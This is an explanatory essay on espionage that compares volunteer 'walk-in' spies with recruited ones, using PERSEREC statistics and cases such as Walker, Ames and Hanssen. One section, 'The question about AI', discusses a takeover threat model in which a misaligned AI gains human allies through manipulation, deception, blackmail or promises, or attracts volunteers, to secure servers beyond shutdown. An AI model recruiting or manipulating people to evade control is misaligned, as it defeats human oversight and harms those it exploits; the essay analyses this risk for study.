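# Volunteers and walk-ins versus recruited spies, and whether a misaligned AI would need to recruit human helpers

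## What volunteers, walk-ins and recruits are

Espionage is the secret delivery of protected information to a foreign power. The people who commit it are either recruits or volunteers. A recruit is a source whom someone else identified, approached and persuaded. A volunteer offers to help a service that had not approached them. Intelligence officers call a volunteer who makes the offer in person a walk-in. The classic example is a stranger who enters an embassy and asks to speak to someone. The distinction between recruits and volunteers affects how intelligence services find sources and how far they can trust them. It also bears on whether an AI system working against human interests would have to seek out human helpers, or whether some people would come forward unasked.

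### The basic terms

Official American usage is a little broader. Reagan's *Terms & Definitions of Interest for Counterintelligence Professionals* (2014), a glossary for US defence staff, defines a volunteer as anyone who initiates contact with a government to offer information or ask for political asylum. This includes call-ins, write-ins and "virtual walk-ins" as well as people who arrive in person. Asylum seekers may have no intention of spying, so the narrower sense, a person who makes the first offer of secrets or help, works better for comparing spies. The KGB, the Soviet security service, preferred "self-recruited agents". The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, used a Russian word meaning "well-wisher".

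Volunteers make contact in more ways than the word walk-in suggests. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, studied 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences and found that contacting a foreign embassy was the most common first step among volunteers who began in 1990 or later. Serov (1962) wrote *Work With Walk-ins* for his officers when he was head of the GRU, and it describes offers made by letter, by telephone and in person. He also described some unusual offers. In 1956 someone left the key to a luggage locker in a Soviet mission's mailbox without saying where the locker was. Two years later an arrow landed in a mission's courtyard carrying a note from someone who wanted to sell information and named a time and place to meet.

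A handler, whom Americans usually call a case officer, is the officer who directs, pays and protects a source. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Glossary of Intelligence Terms and Definitions* (1989) defines a case officer as a professional employee who directs an agent operation, and an agent as someone who acts under an intelligence service's direction. By that definition, a person who walks in, sells one document and leaves is not yet an agent.

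Placement and access are a person's position in an organisation and what that position lets them see, reach or change. A volunteer's good will does not make up for a lack of them. In one of Serov's cases, a 22-year-old in a Scandinavian country came to the Soviet embassy because he supported Soviet policy. He brought aerial photographs of NATO airfields, and on his next visit a secret text on missile training, which he had taken from an officer's safe when the officer left the key in the lock. The Soviet officer who met him thought him sincere and careful. But he was about to leave for a year's posting in another city, where he would no longer have access to anything Moscow wanted, so Moscow decided to drop him tactfully.

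### How recruitment usually runs

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013) describes the recruitment cycle that CIA officers follow. The officer first spots people who could supply something that analysts or policymakers want, then assesses whether a person really has placement and access, and what might motivate them. Next, the officer develops a relationship through meetings, small favours and small requests. A classic early request is for an internal telephone directory, which does little damage but gets the target used to handing over things the public cannot see. The officer then makes the pitch, which is the attempt to recruit. If the target agrees, training and handling follow, with regular tasks and debriefings, until the officer passes the agent to a colleague or ends the relationship.

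A service doesn't have to spot, develop or pitch a volunteer. It still has to assess them, but it does so after the offer and starts with a stranger. Serov warned his officers not to assume that walk-ins were easy because nobody had to go looking for them. He wanted the interviewing officer to establish first what the visitor could supply, and then to probe his motives and find out whether the local counterintelligence service had sent him. Officers use the term "bona fides" for proof that a source is who they say they are, has the access they claim and is not under hostile control. A "dangle" is a false volunteer whom a service sends to deceive or expose its opponent. The service also still has to handle a genuine volunteer, which can go on for years if the source is productive.

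### Spies and leakers

*Why Spy Now?* (Wilder 2017), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, offers working definitions of espionage, leaking and spilling. In espionage, a spy secretly delivers classified information to a party that the spy understands to be working directly against his or her own country. Spies typically have a handler, who tries to keep them undetected and the deliveries going. In leaking, a person makes classified information public without authorisation, usually through journalists or the internet. Most leakers are not paid. Journalists protect their sources and check what they receive, but they do not normally manage sources over the long term as a handler would. Spilling is accidental disclosure.

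Wilder uses "spying" for both espionage and leaking because both involve a deliberate abuse of insider access. Herbig counts leaks as one of five types of espionage, alongside the classic kind, acting as an agent of a foreign government, breaking export control laws and stealing trade secrets. In her study, 95% of the people who began in the 1980s committed classic espionage, compared with 78% of those who began from 1990 on. She attributes the drop to the authorities increasingly treating the other four offences as espionage. The share of "spies" who volunteered is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which offences are counted.

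### Five cases that strain the line

An official who offers to help an intelligence officer after the officer has cultivated him for years is still a recruit, because the service chose and approached him long before he offered. The Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American agency that preceded the CIA, taught its recruiters to bring about such offers. Its instructions, which Burkett reprints, told them to sound out a target with half-suggestions and to "let any concrete suggestions come from him in the first stages". The target may sincerely remember the idea as his own. Cases in which the target never notices the approach are harder to classify. Wilder writes that unscrupulous services may create the crisis that makes spying attractive, for example by driving up a person's gambling debts or steering them into an affair with a partner whom the service controls. If that person then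 walked to the embassy alone, a researcher working from published sources would quite possibly list them as a volunteer.

Public invitations raise the opposite difficulty, because the organisation makes the first move but singles nobody out. The CIA, for example, releases videos telling foreign officials how to get in touch. Some news organisations similarly run web pages, which Wilder calls "leak bait", where leakers can deliver material anonymously. A person who responds is best classed as a volunteer, since no one had identified or approached them in particular. Still, the invitation gives would-be spies the safe customer they need, and it may also persuade a few people who had never considered spying or leaking.

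Volunteers can themselves recruit friends and relatives, which also complicates the distinction and can turn one source into several. When John Walker, a US Navy radioman who had offered himself to the Soviet Union, faced retirement and the loss of his access, he aggressively recruited members of his own family to keep the material coming (Wilder, *Why Spy?*, 2017). The relatives were recruits, but no Soviet officer had to spot or court them, so they took Moscow almost as little effort as volunteers. Among the recruits in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, family or friends brought in 40%.

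In a sting, investigators pose as the foreign service that a would-be spy wants to reach. Whether he counts as a volunteer depends on who made contact first. If a man writes to an embassy and an FBI agent answers in the embassy's name, he volunteered, even though he was deceived about who replied. If the agent telephones first, claiming to be a foreign officer who has heard of the man's money troubles, the government has recruited him and shown only that he could be persuaded. Both men may face the same charge. Herbig's study includes attempted espionage, and about a quarter of the people in it whose espionage began in 1990 or later never passed anything, so any count of volunteers drawn from it includes people whose offers failed.

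Finally, someone may publish secrets without giving them to any state. Many leakers make the first contact, as walk-ins do, but a journalist can also court an official for months, so leakers too may be volunteers or recruits. Leakers usually have no one giving them instructions. Calling them volunteer spies would stretch the term, since they aren't working for a foreign service. But someone who leaks on behalf of a cause that never contacted them has volunteered for that cause without a handler.

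### Who moved first, and who did the persuading

The word "volunteer" is confusing in most of these cases because it covers both who made the first approach and who did the persuading. These can be different parties, even within a single career.

Serov's best example is a man he called M, who came into a Soviet embassy in Europe, said he worked at an important military site and badly needed money, and produced a genuine NATO document as proof. M had no sympathy for the Soviet Union and agreed only to sell single items when he chose. Over the following meetings, the case officer asked about his family and home life, won his confidence, learned his exact job and addresses, and set up signals so that either could summon the other. M had volunteered only to make occasional sales, and it took a skilled officer to turn him into an agent who regularly delivered top secret papers. The CIA officer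 Aldrich Ames also walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to do one deal for $50,000, and his KGB contact talked him into much more.

In 1959 a correspondent who signed himself "Your friend Mun" began posting unsolicited reports to a Soviet embassy. The first were of no interest, but later ones contained valuable documents. The Soviet officers did not reply. In October Mun wrote again to ask whether his letters were arriving, this time giving his real name and address. The officers eventually met him but then broke off contact without explanation, and he came to the Soviet mission in person, carrying more material. Mun made the first move and never needed persuading, but nobody directed him, and he took a risk that a competent handler would have forbidden.

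"Volunteer" can safely describe how a relationship began, but it is weak evidence that the person would have continued, or gone as far, without someone influencing them. Of Serov's two cases, only Mun's shows a volunteer continuing without any encouragement.

### The question about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Some researchers fear that such systems might try to take power from people. They would start at a disadvantage because humans own the machines they run on and can switch them off. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asked how a large number of AIs with roughly human abilities and no bodies could obtain property and servers safe from shutdown. One of his answers was that human allies could rent the servers and buy the premises in their own names. Because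 the property would officially belong to these people, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger. Karnofsky listed several ways to win such allies: manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. These are all methods of recruitment, in which the AI makes the approach.

An AI might not need to approach anyone. Some people might help it out of sympathy, because they believe AI should succeed humanity, or because they hope to gain. The history of people who betrayed an organisation from inside gives some evidence on how often those with useful access volunteer, and what they achieve before anyone directs them. The two questions about first moves and persuasion also apply to AI. A user who offers to help a chatbot after months of flattering conversation is closer to the wartime recruiter's target than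 to Mun. Part of a volunteer's value to a human service is that the service skips the slow work of developing a target, which an officer can do with only a few people at a time. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a study by an American think tank of AI as a tool for intelligence services, estimates that an AI could manage hundreds of such conversations at once. An AI with that capacity may save less work by waiting for volunteers than the GRU did.

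## How many American spies volunteered, 1947 to 2015

Herbig's study of 209 Americans is the fourth report drawn from a database that the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has kept since the late 1980s. The US Defense Department founded PERSEREC in 1986, the year after John Walker's arrest, because a government commission had complained about the lack of research on espionage. PERSEREC's researchers use newspapers, biographies, court documents and other open sources to record each spy's age, job and security clearance, how long the spying lasted, whether the person volunteered and, if not, who recruited them.

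*Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered 117 people. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covered 150. Herbig and Wiskoff had moved the spies of the Second World War, including the group around Julius and Ethel Rosenberg that passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, into a separate file. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) covered 173. Each report reuses most of the cases in the one before, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

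The database includes people without an espionage conviction, such as those who defected, died before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if there is clear evidence that they spied or tried to. It includes only American citizens, so the figures cannot show how spies in other countries began.

### Volunteers and recruits in each period

Herbig sorts the 209 people by when they began spying. She could classify all but two of them as volunteers or recruits.

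| Spying began | Volunteers | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by a friend | Recruited by family | Stopped before passing anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 of 67 (51%) | 26 | 5 | 2 | 6 of 68 (9%) |
| 1980–1989 | 47 of 74 (64%) | 15 | 9 | 3 | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| 1990–2015 | 39 of 66 (59%) | 16 | 8 | 3 | 19 of 67 (28%) |
| Total | 120 of 207 (58%) | 57 | 22 | 8 | 54 of 209 (26%) |

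Volunteers outnumber recruits in every period, though by only one person before 1980. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 207 spies, or about 28%, so the recruitment cycle that Burkett describes can account for little more than a quarter of the known American cases. Foreign services recruited 39% of those who began before 1980, 20% of those who began in the 1980s and 24% of those who began later.

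Friends and relatives recruited the other 30, and many of these recruiters had started as volunteers. In the 1992 data, Wood and Wiskoff found that the recruiter had volunteered in 15 of 17 such cases. Herbig and Wiskoff, whose data left out the wartime spies and added newer cases, found the same in only half of the 18 cases where they knew the recruiter's history. If volunteers also recruited half of the 30 people in the 2017 data, about 135 of the 207 spies (65%) either volunteered or were recruited by a friend or relative who had.

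Herbig and Wiskoff found that 84% of the spies whom foreign services recruited had foreign ties, compared with 33% of volunteers. These ties were relatives, close friends or business contacts overseas, or non-citizens among their family and friends at home. A foreign officer needs a way to meet a target and a reason to think the target might listen, and such ties can provide both. Among uniformed spies, 71% had volunteered, compared with 57% of civilians. The largest group of volunteers, two-fifths of them, worked in communications or intelligence, while the largest group of recruits was scientists and other professionals.

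### How volunteers made contact

Herbig has data on how 107 of the volunteers made their first approach. More than half, 58, contacted a foreign embassy. Another 20 went straight to a foreign official, usually a military attaché or an intelligence officer. Nine used a go-between, seven used the internet, and 13 used other methods, such as the post. In the 1980s, 62% of the volunteers whose method is known approached an embassy. Herbig writes that 39% of that decade's volunteers did so, but her figure is a share of all the decade's spies, including recruits.

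Volunteering at an embassy is risky. The press has often reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies most likely to want American secrets and tries to tap their telephones. Some volunteers took precautions. Charles Anzalone, a Marine corporal deep in debt, called the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1990 on the pretext of asking about a college scholarship. Others knew very little about how espionage worked. In 1976 Edwin Moore, a retired CIA employee, threw a bundle of documents over the wall of a building where Soviet embassy staff lived. A member of the staff thought it was a bomb and gave it to the police unopened. Michael Tobias, a sailor who had stolen code cards, called the US Secret Service to sell them back, apparently because he thought from its name that it dealt in secrets.

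Only one person in the database made contact online in the 1980s. For the period since 1990, Herbig counts six in her table but eight in her text. Six would be about a fifth of the volunteers from those years whose method she knows, while the share who approached embassies fell to 45%. One of those who made contact online was Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer, who began writing to a jihadist website in London around the time of the al-Qaeda attack on the USS *Cole* in 2000. He first ordered videos and then wrote admiringly about the attack's effect on his officers. British police later found a disk at the website founder's home containing classified plans for the movements of Abujihaad's battle group.

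Abujihaad volunteered by email, so he never had to walk past a watched entrance, but his emails survived. American investigators reached him through two other terrorism arrests, those of the website's founder and a former roommate. The roommate described how Abujihaad had panicked at the news and started deleting his messages. He received ten years in prison. His case suggests that the internet makes it easier to volunteer but leaves a record that can be used to convict the sender years later.

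### Caught at the first attempt

Volunteers fail early far more often than recruits do. In the 1992 data, investigators stopped 32 of the 73 volunteers (44%) before they could pass anything, compared with three of the 43 recruits (7%). Wood and Wiskoff explain that to offer secrets, a volunteer usually has to do something that others may notice or report, such as ringing a consulate. A recruit starts out with a contact who already knows how to meet safely, and may also get training. The Soviets, for instance, taught Robert Thompson of the US Air Force how to spy before he began, and he spied until 1963.

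The people who failed were also young and junior. Their median age was 23, compared with 31 for those who passed information. Among spies in uniform, investigators caught 10 of the 13 in the lowest three enlisted grades on the spies' first attempt, and 13 of the 30 in the next three grades. All 11 senior sergeants, petty officers and warrant officers passed information. Age and rank may explain part of the gap between volunteers and recruits, since the foreign services' recruits were older and, if military, more senior. Neither the 1992 report nor the later ones compare volunteers and recruits of the same rank, so it is hard to tell how much of the volunteers' failure was due to their youth and low rank rather than to volunteering.

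Volunteers' majority over recruits nearly disappears if we count only Americans known to have delivered secrets. The 1992 data include 41 such volunteers and 40 such recruits, and the 2002 data include 58 volunteers and 51 recruits.

Most of the failures date from the 1980s, which the press called the decade of the spy. Herbig and Wiskoff suggest that "decade of the unsuccessful spy" would be more accurate. In the 1992 data, 48 people began in that decade, twice as many as in the 1970s. Investigators stopped 28 of them at the first attempt. Only 20 passed anything, one fewer than among those who began in the 1970s. The increase consisted almost entirely of failed attempts, many of them by young enlisted men trying to make money.

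It is unclear why so many tried to spy, or why so many were caught trying. Wood and Wiskoff could not tell from their data whether would-be spies had become less competent or investigators more competent. Herbig and Wiskoff raise the possibility that heavy press coverage of well-paid spies such as Walker gave readers the idea, but nobody had demonstrated this when they wrote. They give more weight to a change in how the government handled the spies it found.

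### Which cases become public

For most of the Cold War, American agencies preferred to deal with spies quietly, because a trial might expose the secrets the spy had sold. In 1954 the CIA and the Justice Department secretly agreed that the CIA alone would decide whether to refer its own people for prosecution, even for espionage. Prosecutors were also reluctant to reveal secrets in court. For example, William Weisband, an Army officer, told the Soviets during the 1940s that American codebreakers could read some of their cables. The FBI identified him from those cables in the early 1950s, but prosecutors would not discuss the codebreaking in court, and he served only a year in jail, for contempt.

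President Ford ended the CIA's agreement in 1976. Griffin Bell, attorney general under President Carter, then set out to show that "you could prosecute these cases without losing the secret". Congress helped with a 1978 law that created a secret court to approve surveillance in intelligence cases and a 1980 law that let judges review classified evidence in private. The Reagan administration said it had doubled the number of people working on counterespionage between 1981 and 1985.

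These changes make it risky to read a trend into the table. Of the 11 cases of American espionage that the government prosecuted between 1966 and 1975, nine went before military courts, so the figures for the early decades describe soldiers much better than intelligence officers. If a CIA employee sold secrets in 1965 and the agency let him retire, he may not appear in any count. Open sources don't show whether the spies missing for this reason were mostly volunteers or mostly recruits. The increase in the share of volunteers from 51% before 1980 to 64% in the 1980s could therefore reflect a real change in how Americans began spying, a new willingness to put sailors on trial, or both.

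The comparison is also complicated because Herbig counts a widening range of offences as espionage. From 2008 on, PERSEREC's criteria explicitly included people charged with acting as unregistered agents of a foreign power, if there was evidence that they had collected information for it. The 2017 data also include exporters of restricted technology, such as John Reece Roth, an emeritus physics professor in Tennessee who was working on drones under an Air Force contract. Roth insisted on employing a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student, although he had been warned that it was illegal to share the technology with foreigners. Herbig includes his hiring of the students in her list of ways that spies since 1990 contacted their recipients without being recruited. Roth acted on his own initiative, but he had little in common with someone who walks into an embassy to sell a document.

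The added offences could raise or lower the volunteer share. Herbig's chapter on leaks discusses eight people individually, among them Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. If she coded all eight as volunteers, removing them would lower the share since 1990 from 39 of 66 to 31 of 58, or 53%. Removing the unregistered agents would probably raise the share, because they include Cuban-Americans whom Cuban intelligence recruited in the 1990s to watch military bases in Florida and report what anyone could see from outside the fence.

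### Correcting for who gets caught

A larger problem is that all four reports include only people who were identified. If volunteers are more likely to be caught than recruits, they will make up a larger share of known spies than of all spies.

The size of the error depends on how much greater the risk is. Suppose that investigators eventually identify 40% of all volunteers but only 20% of all recruits. The 120 known volunteers would then imply 300 volunteers in total, and the 87 known recruits would imply 435 recruits. Volunteers would make up 300 of 735 spies, or about 41%, instead of 58%. The rates of 40% and 20% are invented, but only the ratio between them matters. If *k* is the volunteers' share of known spies and *r* is how many times likelier a volunteer is to be caught than a recruit, then

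true share = (*k* / *r*) ÷ (*k* / *r* + 1 − *k*).

With *k* at 0.58 and *r* at 2, this gives 0.29 ÷ (0.29 + 0.42), which is again about 41%. Volunteers lose their majority once *r* reaches about 1.4, and their true share falls to 32% if *r* is 3. If recruits are instead twice as likely to be caught as volunteers, *r* is one half and the volunteers' true share is 73%.

Nobody knows the value of *r*. In the 1992 report, investigators stopped 44% of volunteers and 7% of recruits at the first attempt, but those percentages cover only spies who were eventually discovered. Calculating *r* would also require data on spies who were never discovered, such as a recruit who sold secrets for twenty years and retired undetected.

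The successive reports offer a rough check, because each includes a new count of the 1980s spies that draws on more years of discoveries.

| Report | Stopped at first attempt | Passed information | Volunteers | Recruits | Volunteer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 28 | 20 | 38 | 10 | 79% |
| 2002 | 29 | 36 | 46 | 19 | 71% |
| 2008 | 29 | 41 | 46 | 24 | 66% |
| 2017 | 29 | 45 | 47 | 27 | 64% |

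The number of people stopped at the first attempt barely changed in 25 years, as one would expect, since they were caught immediately. The number who had passed information more than doubled. Nearly all the people the researchers added after 2002 were recruits, with a net gain for the decade of eight recruits and one volunteer. Over the same years, the count for 1947 to 1979 rose by three recruits and no volunteers. If the spies discovered late are mostly recruits, those not yet discovered may be too.

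This check has weaknesses. The 1992 row includes Anzalone, who began in 1990. The additions between 1992 and 2002 were almost evenly split, with eight volunteers and nine recruits. Some of the later recruits may have entered the database because of the new rule on unregistered agents rather than because they were newly discovered. Still, the decade's share of volunteers fell with every recount.

The length of spies' careers suggests the same bias. In Herbig and Wiskoff's data, volunteers were 92% of the people stopped at the first attempt, 67% of those who lasted less than a year, 52% of those who lasted one to five years, and 42% of those who lasted longer. If spies who are never caught resemble those who lasted longest, the true share of volunteers might also be around two-fifths. That is close to what the formula gives when volunteers run twice the risk, but the group with the longest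 careers contains only 31 people.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite bias, with recruits more likely to be caught than volunteers. A recruit's handler knows the recruit's name and the foreign service keeps it on file, so a defector can expose a recruit who has made no mistakes. Those recruited by friends or relatives may be caught when their recruiter is. Robert Lee Johnson, an Army sergeant who had volunteered to the KGB, recruited his friend James Mintkenbaugh, and both went undetected for more than a decade until Johnson's wife confessed to the FBI and named them. Some volunteers may have sold a single document and never tried again, which would leave investigators very little to find.

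These cases probably don't outweigh the danger of making the first approach, which nearly every volunteer faces and recruits do not. The 58% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for all American spies, and 40% to 50% fits the evidence better. Volunteers would be rare only if they were far more likely to be caught than recruits. Even if they were three times as likely to be caught, they would still make up nearly a third of American spies.

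## Whether the most damaging spies were volunteers

Intelligence officers often say that their best agents were volunteers. An article in Government Executive (2015), an American magazine about the civil service, repeats this and gives the example of Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer who was perhaps Moscow's most damaging agent of recent years. The claim is that volunteers make up a larger share of the worst spies than of spies in general, not that most spies volunteer. If about half of all American spies volunteered, more than half of the worst ones must have done so for the claim to be true. Volunteers could also be a minority of spies and still do most of the harm.

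### Ways to measure damage

Estimates of how many agents died because of Aldrich Ames differ, even though deaths seem the easiest kind of damage to count. Powers, in *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, puts the executions at ten or more, while Campbell (2026), in *Notorious CIA spy whose treachery caused the deaths of countless sources*, gives a dozen. Two spies can also betray the same person. In June 1985, Ames gave the KGB the names of Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers secretly working for the FBI. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, named them again that October. Adding the two spies' totals would count both deaths twice.

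The harm from stolen codes depends on whether the enemy can intercept the coded messages and acts on them. The length of a spy's career is easier to establish, but it measures opportunity more than harm. Volunteers are also a minority of the known American spies with the longest careers, which counts against the claim that the most damaging spies were volunteers.

Official damage assessments try to combine all of this, though governments keep most of the detail secret. John Deutch, then director of the CIA, summarised one in *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment* (1995). He said the United States had lost agents and the intelligence they would have supplied, and that the exposure of American methods had made spying harder in other countries too. He added that Moscow could now use agents under its control to feed the United States selected material. The CIA had passed on reports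 from sources it knew or suspected the KGB controlled, without warning the officials who read them.

Some damage assessments estimate what would have happened in a war that was never fought. Clyde Conrad, an American sergeant in West Germany, sold NATO's war plans to Hungary. General Glenn Otis testified that the West's defeat "would have been assured" if the Soviets had used that intelligence and attacked. There is no obvious way to weigh a hypothetical defeat against ten executions. Any ranking also leaves out spies whom nobody has identified.

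### John Walker

In October 1967 Walker was a warrant officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic submarine force in Norfolk, Virginia, and a bar he had opened was losing money. The U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010) describes how he photocopied a secret document, drove to Washington the next day and walked into the Soviet embassy. The document was a key list with the following month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief, talked to him alone for two hours and gave him a few thousand dollars.

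The Soviets needed the machine or a copy of it, as well as a key list, to read messages. Early in January 1968 Walker supplied a key list for a newer model, the KW-7. Later that month North Korea captured an American spy ship, the USS *Pueblo*, with a KW-7 and its manuals on board. Within two days a North Korean aircraft flew almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship, to Moscow. The Soviets then had access to American naval communications until the Navy replaced the whole system.

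Walker also photographed war plans, operational orders and technical manuals. He later claimed that most of his key lists were out of date, but few commentators believe him. Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed him, said that North Vietnam benefited from his material during the war, but Solomatin said that Moscow shared very little of it, and only in general terms, to protect its source. Ruder (2025), in *Treasonous Tides*, a history of espionage in the US Navy, concludes that Walker's spying could have impaired America's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. Walker spied for more than 17 years, until the FBI arrested him in May 1985.

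### Aldrich Ames

Ames worked in counterintelligence in the CIA's Soviet division and could see the files on its agents. His job also gave him an excuse to meet Soviet diplomats, whom he was supposed to assess as possible sources. On 16 April 1985 he used one of these meetings to enter the Soviet embassy in Washington and leave an envelope for the senior KGB officer there.

According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994), Ames's first note to the Soviet embassy described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The agency believed they were under KGB control, so Ames thought he was giving away almost nothing. He enclosed a page of an internal CIA directory with his own name highlighted and asked for $50,000, but suggested no way of keeping in touch. A Soviet diplomat, Sergey Chuvakhin,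 handed him the cash on 17 May 1985.

On 13 June Ames met Chuvakhin again and gave him between five and seven pounds of CIA messages, which he had carried out of headquarters in plastic bags. The messages identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources on the Soviet Union. Ames told investigators that nobody had prompted him or promised him more money. In a conflicting version, his KGB contact talked him into going further, but that would make Ames look less to blame, so he had little reason to invent his own account. He admitted he partly wanted to get rid of agents who might learn about him and warn the CIA.

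As many as 30 CIA and FBI operations against the Soviet Union collapsed or ran into trouble in 1985 and 1986. Betrayals by Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA employee who had also gone to the KGB after the agency fired him, could explain only some of the losses. Ames kept spying from Rome and then again from Washington. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, almost nine years after his first visit to the embassy. He admitted betraying more than a hundred Soviet and East European cases, for which Moscow had paid him about $2.5 million.

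### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen volunteered more than once. In November 1979, eight months after he joined an FBI counterintelligence squad in New York, he delivered a package to a GRU officer at a Soviet trade organisation. He said he was an FBI agent but did not give his name. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) puts his earnings from the GRU at $21,000 or more. The most significant secret he sold then was the identity of a long-standing FBI source inside the GRU. He stopped in 1981, after his wife caught him reading a message from the Soviets.

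In October 1985 Hanssen wrote to the KGB's Washington station, again hiding his identity, under the alias "Ramon Garcia". Over the next six years he supplied thousands of pages of documents and dozens of computer disks on American strategy for nuclear war, new weapons and the identities of Soviet officers working for the United States. The KGB paid him at least $500,000 and gave him three diamonds. His disclosures contributed to at least three executions, including those of Motorin and Martynov.

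Hanssen broke off contact in December 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. He offered himself to Russian intelligence again in 1999 and continued until the FBI arrested him in February 2001. His spying career spanned 21 years, but he was active for only about ten of them.

### Soviet-bloc officials who volunteered

The Soviet Union suffered comparable losses. Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, volunteered to spy for the West and began meeting American and British officers in April 1961. He passed them secrets about Soviet missiles before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Soviet authorities arrested him in October of that year, about 18 months after the meetings began, and later executed him.

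Dmitri Polyakov, another GRU officer, volunteered to the FBI in New York. The Strand Magazine's *Top Ten Spies of the Cold War*, by the espionage writer Nigel West, dates Polyakov's first offer to January 1962 and says he worked undetected for 23 years. Polyakov was the GRU source whose identity Hanssen had sold. Other volunteers included Adolf Tolkachev, who gave the CIA details of Soviet aircraft radar for years, and Ryszard Kuklinski, a Polish colonel who gave the agency Warsaw Pact war plans.

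In its history of the Tolkachev case, the CIA acknowledges that many of its best agents were volunteers. But this may be because it recruited so few Soviets. Duane Clarridge, a former senior officer, could not recall the agency recruiting a single Soviet through its usual recruitment cycle in 30 years. If nearly all its Soviet agents were volunteers, nearly all the best ones would probably be volunteers too, even if volunteers were no better than recruits.

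### Recruits who did comparable harm

Some of the most damaging spies did not volunteer. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, soon after he left Cambridge University, when he had no secrets to give. He helped the Soviets find his friends Donald Maclean and Guy Burgess, and they also recruited Anthony Blunt and John Cairncross. The five moved into the British Foreign Office and intelligence services, and Philby eventually ran the British section that worked against the Soviet Union.

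Cuba was similarly patient with Ana Montes, whom a fellow graduate student introduced to Cuban intelligence in 1984. She joined the US Defense Intelligence Agency the following year, became its leading analyst on Cuba, and spied until her arrest in 2001. Philby and Montes agreed to spy before they had the access that made them dangerous, unlike Walker and Ames, who already had access when they volunteered.

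Conrad's ring also began with recruitment. According to *Lessons Learned from Historical Counterintelligence Case Studies* (Camp, 2019), Hungarian military intelligence recruited Zoltan Szabo, a Hungarian-born American sergeant, in 1971 by offering him money and promising to treat his parents in Hungary well. By 1975 Szabo had recruited Conrad, who looked after the classified war plans of an American infantry division. Conrad recruited younger soldiers by asking for harmless favours first and stolen documents later. One of them, Roderick Ramsay, used the same technique to recruit his own helpers without telling Conrad. The Hungarians paid Conrad more than $1 million.

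Walker was the only volunteer in his ring. He recruited his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, then his brother Arthur and his son Michael, who copied more than 1,500 documents aboard an aircraft carrier. Such rings were rare. The chapter *Decade of the Spy*, from an official American reader on counterintelligence, counts more than 60 Americans caught or stopped in the 1980s, and most of those outside these two rings worked alone. But a ring's damage is hard to divide among its members. If Walker is credited with everything his ring delivered, the total for volunteers includes secrets that only his recruits could reach.

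### Counting the worst cases

West lists 11 spies and writes that all but two were walk-ins who strolled into the Soviet embassy in Washington. That cannot be literally true, because six of the 11 spied for the West and Hanssen volunteered by letter. His count is defensible if he means that all but two made the first offer. The two exceptions would be Oleg Lyalin, a KGB officer whom a British officer pressured over an affair, and Oleg Gordievsky, whom British intelligence sought out.

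Nine of the 11 spies on West's list volunteered. A random group of 11 would include nine or more volunteers only about 3% of the time if half of all spies volunteer, and about 9% of the time if 58% do. But West was looking for the intelligence officers behind great cases, not sampling at random, and his list leaves out the Cambridge Five, Montes and Conrad, who were all recruited. Adding those seven gives nine volunteers out of 18, or half.

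Counting only Americans gives a similar answer. Of Walker, Ames, Hanssen, Montes and Conrad, three volunteered, which is close to the volunteers' share of all known American spies. Five cases are far too few to settle the question. The case that volunteers did the most damage is stronger if damage is measured by the number of American sources killed, since Ames and Hanssen both volunteered. The evidence shows that volunteers are common among the most damaging spies, but not that they are more common there than among spies in general.

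### Why volunteers might do more harm

Even so, there are good reasons to think a volunteer can be unusually dangerous. A recruiter can approach only people he can identify and meet, and those with the best access are often the hardest to reach. A volunteer already knows what information he can offer. Before Hanssen first contacted the GRU, he had spent hours in a closed file room in New York reading about Soviet espionage cases unrelated to his job, and had worked out who some of the FBI's best sources were.

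Volunteers can also choose when to contact a foreign service. Hanssen approached the KGB in 1985, after a posting in the FBI's Soviet Analytical Unit had given him secrets worth a large payment. Because no foreign officer has courted volunteers, investigators have no early meetings to notice and defectors have no file on the target to steal. Hanssen kept his name from the Russians, and the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes.

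Most volunteers have none of these advantages. The young enlisted men whom investigators caught at their first attempt had little to sell and did not know how to sell it. Volunteers may therefore vary more than recruits in how much harm they do, with many achieving nothing and a few causing disasters. If so, they could be more common among the most damaging spies even if the average volunteer did less harm than the average recruit.

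### What the handlers added

Because Walker volunteered, the KGB didn't have to find him, but it still had to run him. Kalugin spent weeks driving around Washington looking for dead drops, hiding places where a spy and a handler leave things for each other. After the first few weeks, nobody from the KGB met Walker in person for about ten years. He left his material at drops, normally twice a year. The KGB gave him a miniature camera and a device that could read the wiring inside the KL-47, and later paid for a van in which Whitworth could photograph documents near his office.

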